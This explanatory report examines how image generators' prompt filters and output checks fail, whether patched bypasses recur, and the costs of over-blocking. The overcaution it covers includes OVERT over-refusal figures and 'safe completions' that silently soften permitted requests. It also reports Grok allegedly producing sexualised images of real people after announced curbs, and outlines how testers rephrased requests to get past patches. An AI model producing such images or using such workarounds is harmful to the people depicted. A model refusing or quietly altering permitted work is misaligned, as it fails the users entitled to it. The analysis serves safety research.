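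When an image tool removes a woman's hijab from a picture, the result is an ordinary picture of a woman with uncovered hair. An output check that examines only that result would find nothing wrong. Such a check can recognise the nudity that results from removing a dress, but the harm in removing a hijab lies in the difference between the uploaded picture and the new one. The check would have to compare the two to detect the removal, and it still couldn't tell whether the woman in the picture had asked for it.

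The Guardian used an invented woman, so nobody's consent was missing, and a chatbot might treat a photograph of a real person differently. Young doesn't say how many times the newspaper tried each request. The test does show that the two systems treated removing a hijab differently from removing a dress. ChatGPT's stated reason was that removing a dress "would expose the person's body". It later accepted that exposing the hair of someone who wears a hijab can also violate her privacy or religious practice. Chatbots' explanations of their own behaviour are often unreliable, so these replies are poor evidence of the companies' actual rules.

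In the case that prompted the test, Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament for the far-right National Rally, had posted on X a picture of a real woman, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. The Guardian could not establish what software had made the altered picture.

In November 2026 Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X over pictures of her that Grok had allegedly made and posted. Her allegations remain unproven. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges in the complaint that X users replied to a photograph she had posted and asked Grok for sexually explicit pictures of her. The results allegedly included pictures of her in bikinis and lingerie, and one with her hijab and original outfit removed.

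As the complaint describes them, those requests were open about what they wanted, so their wording gave a prompt filter plenty of evidence. An output check would have had more trouble with the bikini pictures, since what made them abusive, if the allegations are true, was that she was real and hadn't agreed. Grok also allegedly posted the pictures in public replies, so if the last check missed them, everyone on the site could have seen them, not just the person who asked.

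Purpose is similarly hard to judge from the finished picture. A realistic image of a wounded soldier might illustrate a history lesson or form part of a threat. The prompt sometimes helps. In April, OpenAI described its monitor as trained to reason about content policies, and in September it added "prompt intent" to that description. But people can lie about why they want a picture, and many give no reason.

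### A check enforces only the rules it has

Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American think tank, told the Guardian that removing Muslim women's veils in images "may not be distinctly violative" of platform rules but is still harmful. If a provider has no rule against such images, an output check that passes one is working correctly. Better recall wouldn't help, because recall measures only the share of existing policy violations that the check catches.

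Providers can add rules, but a rule that mentioned only hijabs would not stop similar edits. The newspaper also tested a Sikh man's turban and a Catholic nun's habit, and ChatGPT removed both. A broader rule against removing religious dress would have to allow for people editing pictures of themselves, or a costume designer who wants to see an actor without a nun's habit.

OpenAI found a very different kind of missing rule while testing Images 2.0. It tried prompts for pictures, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to review the results. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough to potentially help. A check for violence and sexual content would pass such a diagram because it contains no blood or nudity. OpenAI wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and had the monitor apply it to everything going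 into and out of the generator. It then tested the monitor on 772 images of this type and reported that the monitor performed about as well as the company's equivalent checks on text.

Checking the output is also harder for the short looping animations that Images 2.6 can make, because a forbidden subject may appear in only some of the frames. Suppose a clown walks through three frames of a 24-frame animation of the garden party. A check that examined four frames at random would miss all three clown frames about 56% of the time, even if it recognised every clown it was shown. Examining all 24 frames solves that problem but takes more computation and creates more chances for a false alarm. Some harm may also depend on the movement, even when each frame is acceptable on its own.

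### The picture already exists

An output check runs only after the provider has made the image. If OpenAI's safeguards had run in their usual order on the 685 violating images from standard mode, the prompt filter would have stopped 529 before the model generated them. The output check would have withheld another 129, and 27 would have reached a user. With the output check alone, the system would have generated all 685 and withheld 598. Most withheld images only waste computing power, but a sexual image of a child is a serious harm even if no user sees it.

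## Do bypasses return after they are patched?

In most published cases, someone got similar images from the same product after the company announced a fix. But testers rarely publish retests in which the bypass no longer works, so we can't estimate from these cases how often patches work.

### What a successful retest proves

If the provider that bans clowns discovers that people are getting clown images by asking for a circus entertainer, it could respond in several ways, each of which leaves a different gap.

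The quickest patch is to block that wording in the prompt filter. A paraphrase, such as "someone who works in a big top", may then get through because the patch blocks a phrase, not the idea behind it. If the original request still works, the patch has failed altogether, perhaps because it covers the website but not the phone app, or because a later update removed it.

The provider could instead retrain the filter on several hundred paraphrases. The new filter should recognise most rewordings of the request, including some that nobody has typed before. It may still miss a new kind of request, such as one for a picture book scene that happens to include a clown, because none of its training examples resembled it.

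Changing the model blocks a wider range of requests. If training has made the model much less likely to draw clowns, the wording of the request matters less. A new kind of request could still defeat this patch, for example by getting the model to give one party guest a wig, a red nose and enormous shoes. Further training could also undo the patch. Friedrich and colleagues found that such training can make a model less safe even if the new pictures are harmless, so an unrelated update might make even the original request work again.

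A bypass recurs when the same request, or a variation of it, again produces the same kind of harmful image. If a new kind of request produces that image, it is fairer to call it a new bypass, since the patched prompt filter may still be working as intended. A company that claimed to have fixed its output check would have less of an excuse, because that check examines the same kind of image in either case.

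People who aren't trying to beat a filter also word their requests in many ways. Parents describe birthday parties in thousands of ways, so blocking the one description that produced a clown would barely reduce the risk for other parents.

A single success also doesn't prove that a patch did nothing. Suppose a request produced a clown in half of all attempts before the patch and in 2% afterwards. Someone who tried it 50 times would still have about a 64% chance of getting at least one clown. They could then truthfully report that the bypass still worked, even though the patch had reduced its success rate by 96%.

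### Microsoft's fixes in 2024

In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, they came from 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Microsoft's image generator Designer to make such pictures of celebrities. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Microsoft added protections, including stronger filtering of text prompts.

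The best evidence that the fix worked comes from the users it was meant to stop. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* reports that one of them complained "It's toast now" because requests for named celebrities were returning generic women. Public records of failures to reproduce a bypass are rare, and this one is fairly persuasive because these users badly wanted their requests to work. But it covers only the first few days and the requests they already knew.

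Microsoft's fix for Copilot Designer that March was narrower. It followed the letter from Shane Jones, the Microsoft engineer who had complained about harmful images from benign requests. CNBC reported within days that Microsoft had begun blocking some of those prompts, but that other ordinary prompts still produced violent and sexualised pictures. The patch had never covered these other prompts, so users didn't need to invent variations to get around it.

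### Intimate images from ChatGPT

Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) concerns sexualised images of both invented and real people. According to the report, Mindgard found the problem on 1 January 2026, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but in June Mindgard said it could still produce such images and showed the BBC a new one.

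Published accounts differ on how Mindgard got past OpenAI's patch. Malwarebytes says Mindgard adjusted the same prompt. That would make it a variation on the earlier request and suggest that OpenAI had blocked little more than the original wording. The BBC's article, republished by MyJoyOnline, describes an alternative approach, which could mean a new kind of request that might get past even a much better patch. Mindgard's own entry lists no patch or retest, so it doesn't show which account is right.

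### Grok after the January curbs

On 14 January 2026, X announced restrictions to stop Grok from undressing real people in pictures (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The changes blocked sexualised images in Grok's public posts on X and added further limits where such content is illegal.

Nine reporters then tested the chatbot for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked Grok to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts on 14–16 January, and for 29 of 43 on 27–28 January.

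The curbs had some effect. Grok's public account was producing fewer sexualised images, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, which carried the Reuters findings. But people could still get them by asking the chatbot.

The reporters' requests were explicit, so they are evidence about X's patch, not about benign wording. In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person in the photograph was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. The text of the prompts contained enough information for a filter to block them. Reuters ran identical or nearly identical prompts through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused to produce any images.

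Grok's success rate fell from 82% in the first round to 67% in the second, but X may not have improved anything. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, but some were follow-ups in the same conversation. The prompt lists also differed, since one round had 55 prompts and the other 43. Reuters could not determine whether the model, the policy or chance was responsible, and X and xAI did not say what they had changed.

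There is also no comparable count from before the curbs, so 45 out of 55 could be a large improvement or none. The first round began on the day of X's announcement, when some changes may not yet have taken effect.

Failures were hard to interpret too. Grok failed to produce the requested images 24 times across the two rounds, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. At other times it gave no response, showed a generic error or drew somebody else. A generic error might come from a safeguard or from an overloaded server.

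### The cases side by side

| Report | Patch | Retest | Result | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Designer: sexual images of celebrities, January 2024 | Added protections, including stronger text filtering | Within days | Known requests returned generic women | Users, as quoted by B&T |
| Copilot Designer: harmful images from benign requests, March 2024 | Blocked some prompts | Within days | Other ordinary prompts still worked | CNBC |
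| Grok: sexualised images of real people, January 2026 | Curbs announced on 14 January | 14–16 and 27–28 January | Explicit requests worked 45 times out of 55, then 29 out of 43 | Reuters |
| ChatGPT: intimate images, January 2026 | Fix, date not published | By June | A varied or new kind of request worked | Mindgard |
| ChatGPT: violence and sexual images from an altered viral prompt, May 2026 | Added safeguards, announced in June | June and July | Varied requests worked | Mindgard |

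None of these cases has a success rate from both before and after the patch. For ChatGPT, the company that found each bypass also chose the retest and announced the result.

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company White Circle, found that prompts that once worked often fail on newer commercial image generators, but that new kinds of request can still produce violating images from them.

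### What happens when researchers rerun the same prompts?

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by rerunning a fixed set of prompts later. The most systematic example concerns text. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi and colleagues (2026) took 90 prompts from a 2023 study and ran them on six chatbots in November 2025. The prompts asked for false health claims, such as that sunscreen causes cancer. Thirty asked directly, and the other 60 used two styles of indirect wording.

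ChatGPT and Google's chatbot both produced disinformation in response to direct prompts in 2023, but refused all 30 direct prompts in 2025. Microsoft's Copilot, however, refused every direct prompt in 2023 and produced disinformation for 14 of the 30 in 2025. Its underlying model had changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in between, so a newer model did not guarantee a safer product.

Gemini refused every direct prompt but produced disinformation for all 30 prompts in one indirect style and 28 of 30 in the other. Anyone who retested it with only direct requests would have concluded that the problem was fixed. ChatGPT refused both the direct and the indirect prompts, which is much better evidence of a general improvement.

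Even ChatGPT's result does not rule out occasional failures. A system that failed on 10% of direct prompts would have about a 4% chance of passing all 30. The researchers compared products two years apart and did not test patches for particular reports. Their results show that safeguards can get better or worse, but not how often a specific fix fails.

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, reran prompts from the spring on six image generators in October for *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026). It found real safety improvements at only one company. Two others had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the rest had changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

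OpenAI was the company that improved. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in response to prompts about election fraud, but in October it consistently drew cartoons. In the first round, a slower version of ChatGPT refused to remove a label marking a government memo as fictional, while a faster version removed it. In October, the slower version refused to make the memo at all, and the faster one drew a cartoon of it. Testing only the slower version would not have revealed the faster version's failure or its later fix.

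Meta AI, by contrast, refused to make a picture of a fake executive order in April but produced it in October from the same request, with no new workaround. Meta's safeguards may have weakened, but the change could also be chance. A system that produced the picture half the time in both months would have a 25% chance of refusing a single request in April and fulfilling a single request in October.

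These were election fakes, which companies may treat very differently from sexual or violent images. But comparing versions is useful for any image generator, because a patch in one mode may be missing from another.

### How much effort does a bypass take?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measures how long experts need to break a system's safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested. But of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other.

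Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said the time needed to jailbreak models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that biological misuse took about five hours to unlock, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributes the gains to engineering investment, not to models becoming more intelligent. Differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

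Better safeguards against biological weapons therefore don't imply better image safeguards. A company might have spent years on the biological safeguards and a few weeks on the image ones. The institute also mainly tests language models, and it looks for universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across a range of harmful requests. Getting one forbidden picture could take much less time than finding a universal jailbreak.

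More recent tests of text models also show large differences in how hard they are to break. By May 2026, the institute's red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In July, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack it ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated cost of $14,000. The cost of breaking the four models varied more than a hundredfold, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

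The claim that every system can be broken depends partly on how long testers keep trying. With unlimited time, they might eventually bypass nearly every patch, and the recurrence rate would approach 100% for good and bad patches alike. Recording the time or money each bypass took would distinguish a patch that lasts ten minutes from one that lasts seven hours. The extra time could deter someone who is merely curious, though perhaps not someone determined to humiliate a colleague.

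### Is there a true recurrence rate?

Nobody has published one for image generators. The calculation itself would be simple:

recurrence rate = patched bypasses that return ÷ patched bypasses retested

The second number is harder to establish because researchers would need a list of all the reports that companies had patched, or a random sample of them, including those that never reached the news. Companies presumably keep such lists, but public records are little help. The OECD's entry *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions*, for example, classifies the incident by industry, type of harm and people affected, but has no category for the date of a patch or the result of a retest.

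The testers would then have to choose their method in advance. They would run the original request a set number of times, then a set number of variations, with the same product settings and grader as before the patch. They would have to count new kinds of request separately and limit the time spent looking for them. Otherwise a patch might seem to fail just because a tester had spent longer looking for ways around it.

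The set number of attempts has to be large. If a patched request still works 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Testing hundreds of reports this way would require automated access, which many image generators did not offer in 2024, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*.

Companies sometimes publish part of the evidence needed to answer this question. Anthropic said that an updated classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked a particular exploit in over 99% of cases, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses, prompt industry response*. That figure is more useful than an announcement of "additional safeguards", but it covers one exploit in a text model and doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations.

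### How publishing only successes distorts the record

Suppose the provider that bans clowns patches 50 bypasses, and outside testers retest them all and find that 20 work again, a true recurrence rate of 40%. The testers publish 16 of the 20 successes but only three of the 30 failures, because readers are more interested in bypasses that return. The public sees 19 retests, 16 of them successful, for an apparent recurrence rate of 84%.

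If the testers published none of their failed attempts, the apparent return rate would be 100%, even if only one of the 50 bypasses had returned. Four of the five cases in the table above involve requests that still worked after a patch, but we could see that record whether companies' patches usually fail or usually hold.

Testers add to the distortion. They are more likely to retest a bypass that attracted attention, and if they stop at the first success, they may never record how many attempts failed before it.

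Some successful bypasses also go unpublished. People who use them to make abusive pictures have strong reason to keep quiet, and a company that discovers its patch has failed may fix it without telling anyone. The published record could therefore miss many recurrences while also exaggerating the share of patches that fail.

Responsible testers often withhold their prompts, which prevents misuse but also prevents other researchers from checking whether a patch still works. A trusted body could keep the prompts private, run the retests itself, and publish how many patched bypasses it tried, how many returned and how much effort each took. This seems feasible, since the UK AI Security Institute already works with developers on their safeguards.

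## What reduces the problem, and what does it cost?

Besides filtering requests and checking images, providers can change what the model learns, how it responds to a risky request, and who may keep using it. Most of these measures are better at stopping people who want forbidden pictures than at preventing accidents like the clown at the garden party.

### Cleaning the training pictures

The earliest remedy is to run a classifier over the training pictures before training and remove the ones it flags. OpenAI says it used safety classifiers this way for Images 2.5, to keep out or reduce harmful material such as sexual content involving minors.

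The experiment by Friedrich and colleagues gives the best evidence of the effect of removing unsafe pictures. These made up 1.2% of the original collection, and removing them cut the rate of unsafe images from adversarial prompts by about a fifth, from 22.8% to 18.3%. Standard measures of image quality hardly changed.

Filtering helped most with nudity and sexual content, which are visually distinctive. Hateful images and images of self-harm showed no clear relation to the share of unsafe training pictures, perhaps because they depend more on context. The number of pictures removed also did not predict the benefit well. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training pictures but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 percentage points that unsafe pictures added to the overall rate, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points.

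Stricter filtering soon brings smaller returns. Requiring all four classifiers to pass a picture removed another 14.7% of the collection and improved the result by three percentage points. The team also trained a model on 1.5 million filtered pictures from the web instead of AI-generated ones, and it produced unsafe images for 23.1% of the test prompts. The main results may therefore be better than companies that train on web pictures would get.

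Later training also reduces the benefit of filtering the training data. After the same extra training on harmless pictures, the gap between the cleanest model and the most contaminated one shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. Filtering left the rate of harmful images from safe prompts at about 1%, so the parent planning a garden party would probably notice no difference.

### Making the model forget

Developers can also train a finished model to stop drawing a particular thing. Under the clown ban, they might train the generator until a request for a clown produces an ordinary party guest. This takes far less computation than retraining from scratch on cleaner pictures.

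Training a generator to remove a concept also tends to fix one problem at a time. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) left these methods out of the tests in *OVERT*, a study of over-blocking, because the methods usually deal with isolated problems. After clowns are removed, for example, a generator may still be able to draw wigs, red noses and enormous shoes. Extending the training to cover those may also make it worse at drawing fancy-dress parties.

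Changing the text encoder is a broader approach. Friedrich and colleagues tried SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP altered by safety training. With filtered training pictures, the rate of unsafe images was 14.7% with CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, and image quality was nearly identical. Much of SafeCLIP's advantage remained after the extra training that reduced the benefit of filtering.

A simpler version of the idea, removing the direction in the encoder's numbers that corresponded to unsafe content, failed. The rate rose from 15.6% to 16.8%, so there doesn't seem to be a single direction that developers can remove to eliminate harm. Developers also can't easily swap the encoder once they have started training a generator around it, and some newer systems don't have a separate encoder.

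### Asking what the user wants

If harmful content enters through details that a prompt leaves open, the system could ask about them. For the garden party, it might ask who the guests are and whether there should be an entertainer. In the invented breakdown of party scenes earlier, the whole 1% risk of a clown came from parties with an entertainer or a circus theme. A parent who ruled out both would face no risk of a clown, as long as the model followed those instructions.

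But the system would have to question 100 parents to prevent one clown image. If ChatGPT asked a question before one image in ten, it would ask users about 400 million questions a week. Questions make more sense when a prompt names no subject, because a person with an ordinary purpose can easily supply one. They do little to stop disguised requests, because someone who wants a clown can give a harmless-sounding answer. There is little evidence for this remedy, and the case for it rests mostly on research on ambiguous prompts.

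A language model could fill in the details without asking the user, but it might get them wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested a related kind of rewriting, in which a language model rephrased harmless prompts so that image generators would stop refusing them. Google's Imagen 3 refused 48% of prompts that touched on illegal activities, such as crime in a video game, before rewriting and 2% after. Human judges found that only 44% of those rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. Of the rewritten prompts that touched on sex, 66% kept their meaning, and Imagen 3 still refused about half of them.

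### Answering with a safe picture

A model can respond to a risky request by drawing a similar but acceptable image instead of refusing. The thinking mode of Images 2.0 does this, and OpenAI calls it a safe completion.

In the company's April 2026 test, standard mode produced violating images for 685 of 3,112 adversarial prompts (22.0%). Thinking mode produced them in 464 of 6,944 generations from the same prompts (6.7%). Both figures cover the model's images before any output check.

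This is the largest reduction that any of these remedies has shown in a commercial product. OpenAI attributes it to safe completions, but thinking mode also reasons about the request and can search the web, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the training. With the prompt filter and output check applied, the two modes were about equally safe. The main gain is that the model generates far fewer violating images, which matters most for images that do harm even if they never leave the company's servers.

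A softened image is harder to notice than a refusal. A teacher who asks for a picture of a medieval battlefield might get a tidy field with some tired soldiers and never learn that the system had changed the request. Softening hardly matters for a birthday card, but in a history lesson it could be worse than a refusal. OpenAI's card gives no figure for how often thinking mode changes a request that the rules allow.

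Another approach is to repair the image after it is generated. *SafeEditor* (2025) describes a model that checks an image and edits out the unsafe part. If three rounds of editing don't fix the image, the system treats it as unsafe. In the researchers' tests, it rejected fewer harmless images than common prompt filters and output checks did. This would suit the parent, since the system could paint a balloon over the clown and keep the rest of the party scene. But editing takes extra computation, and the model can only fix problems it detects.

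### Judging the prompt and the picture together

Systems that edit uploaded pictures need a check that considers both the instruction and the picture. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* that some commercial systems were far from doing this. They paired 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with nine editing instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the brightness. Three were to hide sensitive content, and three were to add or emphasise something harmful.

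The team sent all 5,940 combinations to a Gemini image model and an OpenAI one through the companies' APIs. Gemini refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions and the OpenAI model refused 81.6%. When the instruction was neutral and the picture was unsafe, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%. For harmful instructions, refusal rates with safe and unsafe pictures differed by less than half a percentage point.

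Both systems also refused about a fifth of the requests to blur, obscure or tone down something in an unsafe picture. A check that correctly judged the request and picture together would allow most of these, because the person is trying to make the picture less harmful.

Sexual pictures were the exception. The OpenAI model carried out 60.4% of the requested edits to safe pictures in that category and 14.8% of those to unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have had longer to build good nudity detectors. If so, detectors for other categories could also improve with time.

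These models were older than the ones in ChatGPT and Gemini today, and the study gives stronger evidence that joint judgement is needed than that it helps. OpenAI has not published separate results for the joint analysis in Images 2.5. Some of the answers are also matters of opinion. For example, brightening a violent photograph creates no new violence, and the person asking may be a news editor or someone who wants to spread the picture.

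### Watching accounts afterwards

A provider can review an account's past requests and suspend people who keep trying to get forbidden images. OpenAI describes such a system for biological misuse of Images 2.0 and 2.5. Automated tools and human reviewers look for patterns, using signals such as the image monitor's verdicts, and the company suspends some accounts. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) also lists public reports on enforcement and work with the clearing house NCMEC.

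Reviewing accounts that are flagged repeatedly works better than relying on any single check. Suppose a check catches 90% of violating requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Someone who tries 20 times to get a forbidden picture would be flagged about 18 times, while someone who makes 100 harmless pictures would be flagged about once. A provider that reviews every account with at least five flags would find nearly everyone who made 20 such attempts.

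It would also review about 3,400 of every million people in the second group, even if false alarms fell on users at random. In practice, they will be concentrated among certain users. Someone who designs posters for horror films, for example, will set off the same false alarm every week, so suspending accounts automatically would penalize people whose work is permitted but looks alarming.

Monitoring works only after the fact. It doesn't help the parent, who did nothing wrong, and it does little for the person in a fake nude that someone has already posted. It also requires the company to keep and examine users' prompts, and it can't cover models people run on their own computers.

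### How many harmless requests does each catch cost?

The number of harmless requests a filter blocks for each violating one it catches depends on how common violating requests are. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of OpenAI's 4 billion images a week comes from one request, and that one request in 10,000 would produce a violating image. Suppose also that a filter catches 90% of violating requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. All three rates are assumed.

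Of 4 billion requests a week, 400,000 would be violating. The filter would stop 360,000 of them and miss 40,000. It would also block 1% of the harmless requests, or about 40 million. That is about 111 harmless requests refused for each violating request stopped.

Wrong refusals also increase as the service grows. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported more than 3 billion images a week in September, so the same filter would have wrongly blocked about 10 million fewer requests a week two months earlier.

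If violations were ten times as common, the filter would refuse about 11 harmless requests for each violating one it stopped. If they stayed at one in 10,000, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for it to stop as many violating requests as harmless ones.

A second, slower check on the flagged requests gets closer to that. If it confirmed 95% of the real violations and cleared 95% of the false alarms, the system would stop 342,000 violating images and wrongly block roughly 2 million requests, or six for every violating image stopped. The second check would examine only about 1% of all requests. This calculation assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which is optimistic if both checks react to the same words.

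The trade-off is very different where most people request forbidden images. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics set up its own image editors on Spaces, the part of the model-sharing website Hugging Face where visitors can run AI models in a browser. The editors recorded requests but produced no images. Of about 1,000 requests, 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and 95% targeted women. The group also found that 6.7% targeted a minor.

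The same filter gives these results if every sexual request counts as a violation:

| | General service | Test editors |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4 billion | 1,000 |
| Violating requests | 400,000 (assumed) | 730 |
| Stopped | 360,000 | 657 |
| Missed | 40,000 | 73 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 40 million | About 3 |
| Harmless requests blocked per violation stopped | 111 | Less than 0.01 |

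Some sexual requests may have been harmless, for example if people were editing pictures of themselves. Counting only the requests to undress or sexualise someone, about 61% of the total, the filter would stop 545 and wrongly block four.

Even a crude filter is worthwhile on a site like this. A provider could accept false alarms on 20% of harmless requests to raise recall to 99%. Out of 1,000 requests, the filter would miss seven violations and wrongly block 54 harmless requests. At OpenAI's scale, the same false-alarm rate would mean about 800 million wrong refusals a week.

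The requests came from people who had sought out an image editor on Hugging Face, so the 73% figure can't be applied to ChatGPT's users. But the Spaces they could have used instead had few safeguards. AI Forensics plainly asked nine models behind the site's top-ranked image editors to undress an AI-generated woman, and seven complied. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking outputs, although Hugging Face's rules prohibit intimate images made without consent. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that the findings drew the attention of regulators in the EU and the UK.

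### How much do real systems over-block?

Cheng and colleagues built OVERT to measure this. It contains 4,600 prompts that sound risky but are harmless, such as one for a tutorial on fireworks in the video game Minecraft. The researchers also wrote a harmful counterpart for many of them. They then counted refusals by five systems:

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
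| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL-E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Like I2P's creators, the researchers chose prompts likely to cause problems, keeping only those that another AI model had tended to refuse. The figures therefore don't measure how often an ordinary user gets refused. All five systems are also old now.

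OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts in ChatGPT as it did for developers. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter filtering for the general public. If so, much of the over-blocking is the company's choice, and it could reduce it without changing the image model.

Across systems and types of harm, refusals of harmless prompts rose closely with safety on harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, but their table shows that it can be partly avoided. The developer version of DALL-E 3 refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3. On illegal activities, two systems refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%.

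Newer figures for edits are lower. In Yang and colleagues' test, Gemini blocked about 11% of neutral and protective edits to safe pictures, and the OpenAI model blocked 7%. Many of those pictures were close in theme to forbidden content. On 200 ordinary photographs, the rates fell to 3.6% and 0.7%. These lower rates are probably closer to what most people experience, and they are still enough to produce millions of wrong refusals at the scale of these products.

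Users have complained that Gemini became stricter in August 2026. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog The AI Downside, collects complaints about blocked fiction and a blocked question about document formatting. Nearly all the complaints concern text. The post's main evidence on images is one user's set of 26 tests, which it dates to August in one place and to the day after its own publication in another. Some users were evidently annoyed, but the post can't show how often Gemini refuses harmless images.

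### Should the limits be stricter?

People who want stricter limits consider the refusal of some harmless requests, such as one for a birthday picture, minor compared with the harm to a person whose picture is misused. She may never have used the image generator or agreed to its terms, and she can't stop others from uploading her photograph. An article from USENIX, an American computing association, cites research finding that sexual image abuse can cause harms similar to those of other sexual violence. One site that makes fake nudes claimed to have more than 100,000 daily users.

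AI Forensics argues that much of this abuse is preventable. In August 2026 it built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Hugging Face Space can produce non-consensual intimate images, and used it to find Spaces that could. Hugging Face could run a similar test without reading users' requests.

Stricter limits also restrict people with good reasons to show difficult things. On the OVERT benchmark, which classes sex education as harmless, Imagen 3 refused 68% of the harmless prompts in the sexual category, and FLUX1.1-Pro refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence. Such a system would be close to unusable for an illustrator of war novels, and might be for a charity that makes leaflets about sexual health.

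News and political images are especially hard to handle. The collection that Yang and colleagues used has a category for political content, which covers politicians, ballot boxes and protests. Gemini carried out only 34.8% of the edits to pictures labelled unsafe in that category, while the OpenAI model carried out 70.4%. Only a third of the instructions were harmful, so even if Gemini refused all of those, it must also have refused nearly half of the neutral and protective ones. Some of those refusals may have prevented propaganda, but a rule that stops people from brightening a photograph of a protest would also hinder news reporting.

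Most people would probably accept refusing 111 harmless requests to spare one woman a realistic fake nude that her colleagues might see, but far fewer would accept it to prevent one bloody cartoon. Both sides of the disagreement can be right if the provider sets separate limits for each kind of image. The case for strictness is strongest for sexualised edits of real people, because the victim is identifiable and few legitimate uses are lost.

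A conflict remains over invented scenes of violence or sex, where no identifiable person is harmed but many viewers would be upset. Refusing these requests hinders artists and teachers, while a looser limit exposes more people to pictures they didn't want. Better checks would reduce both problems, but someone would still have to decide how many refused illustrations are acceptable to prevent one distressing picture.
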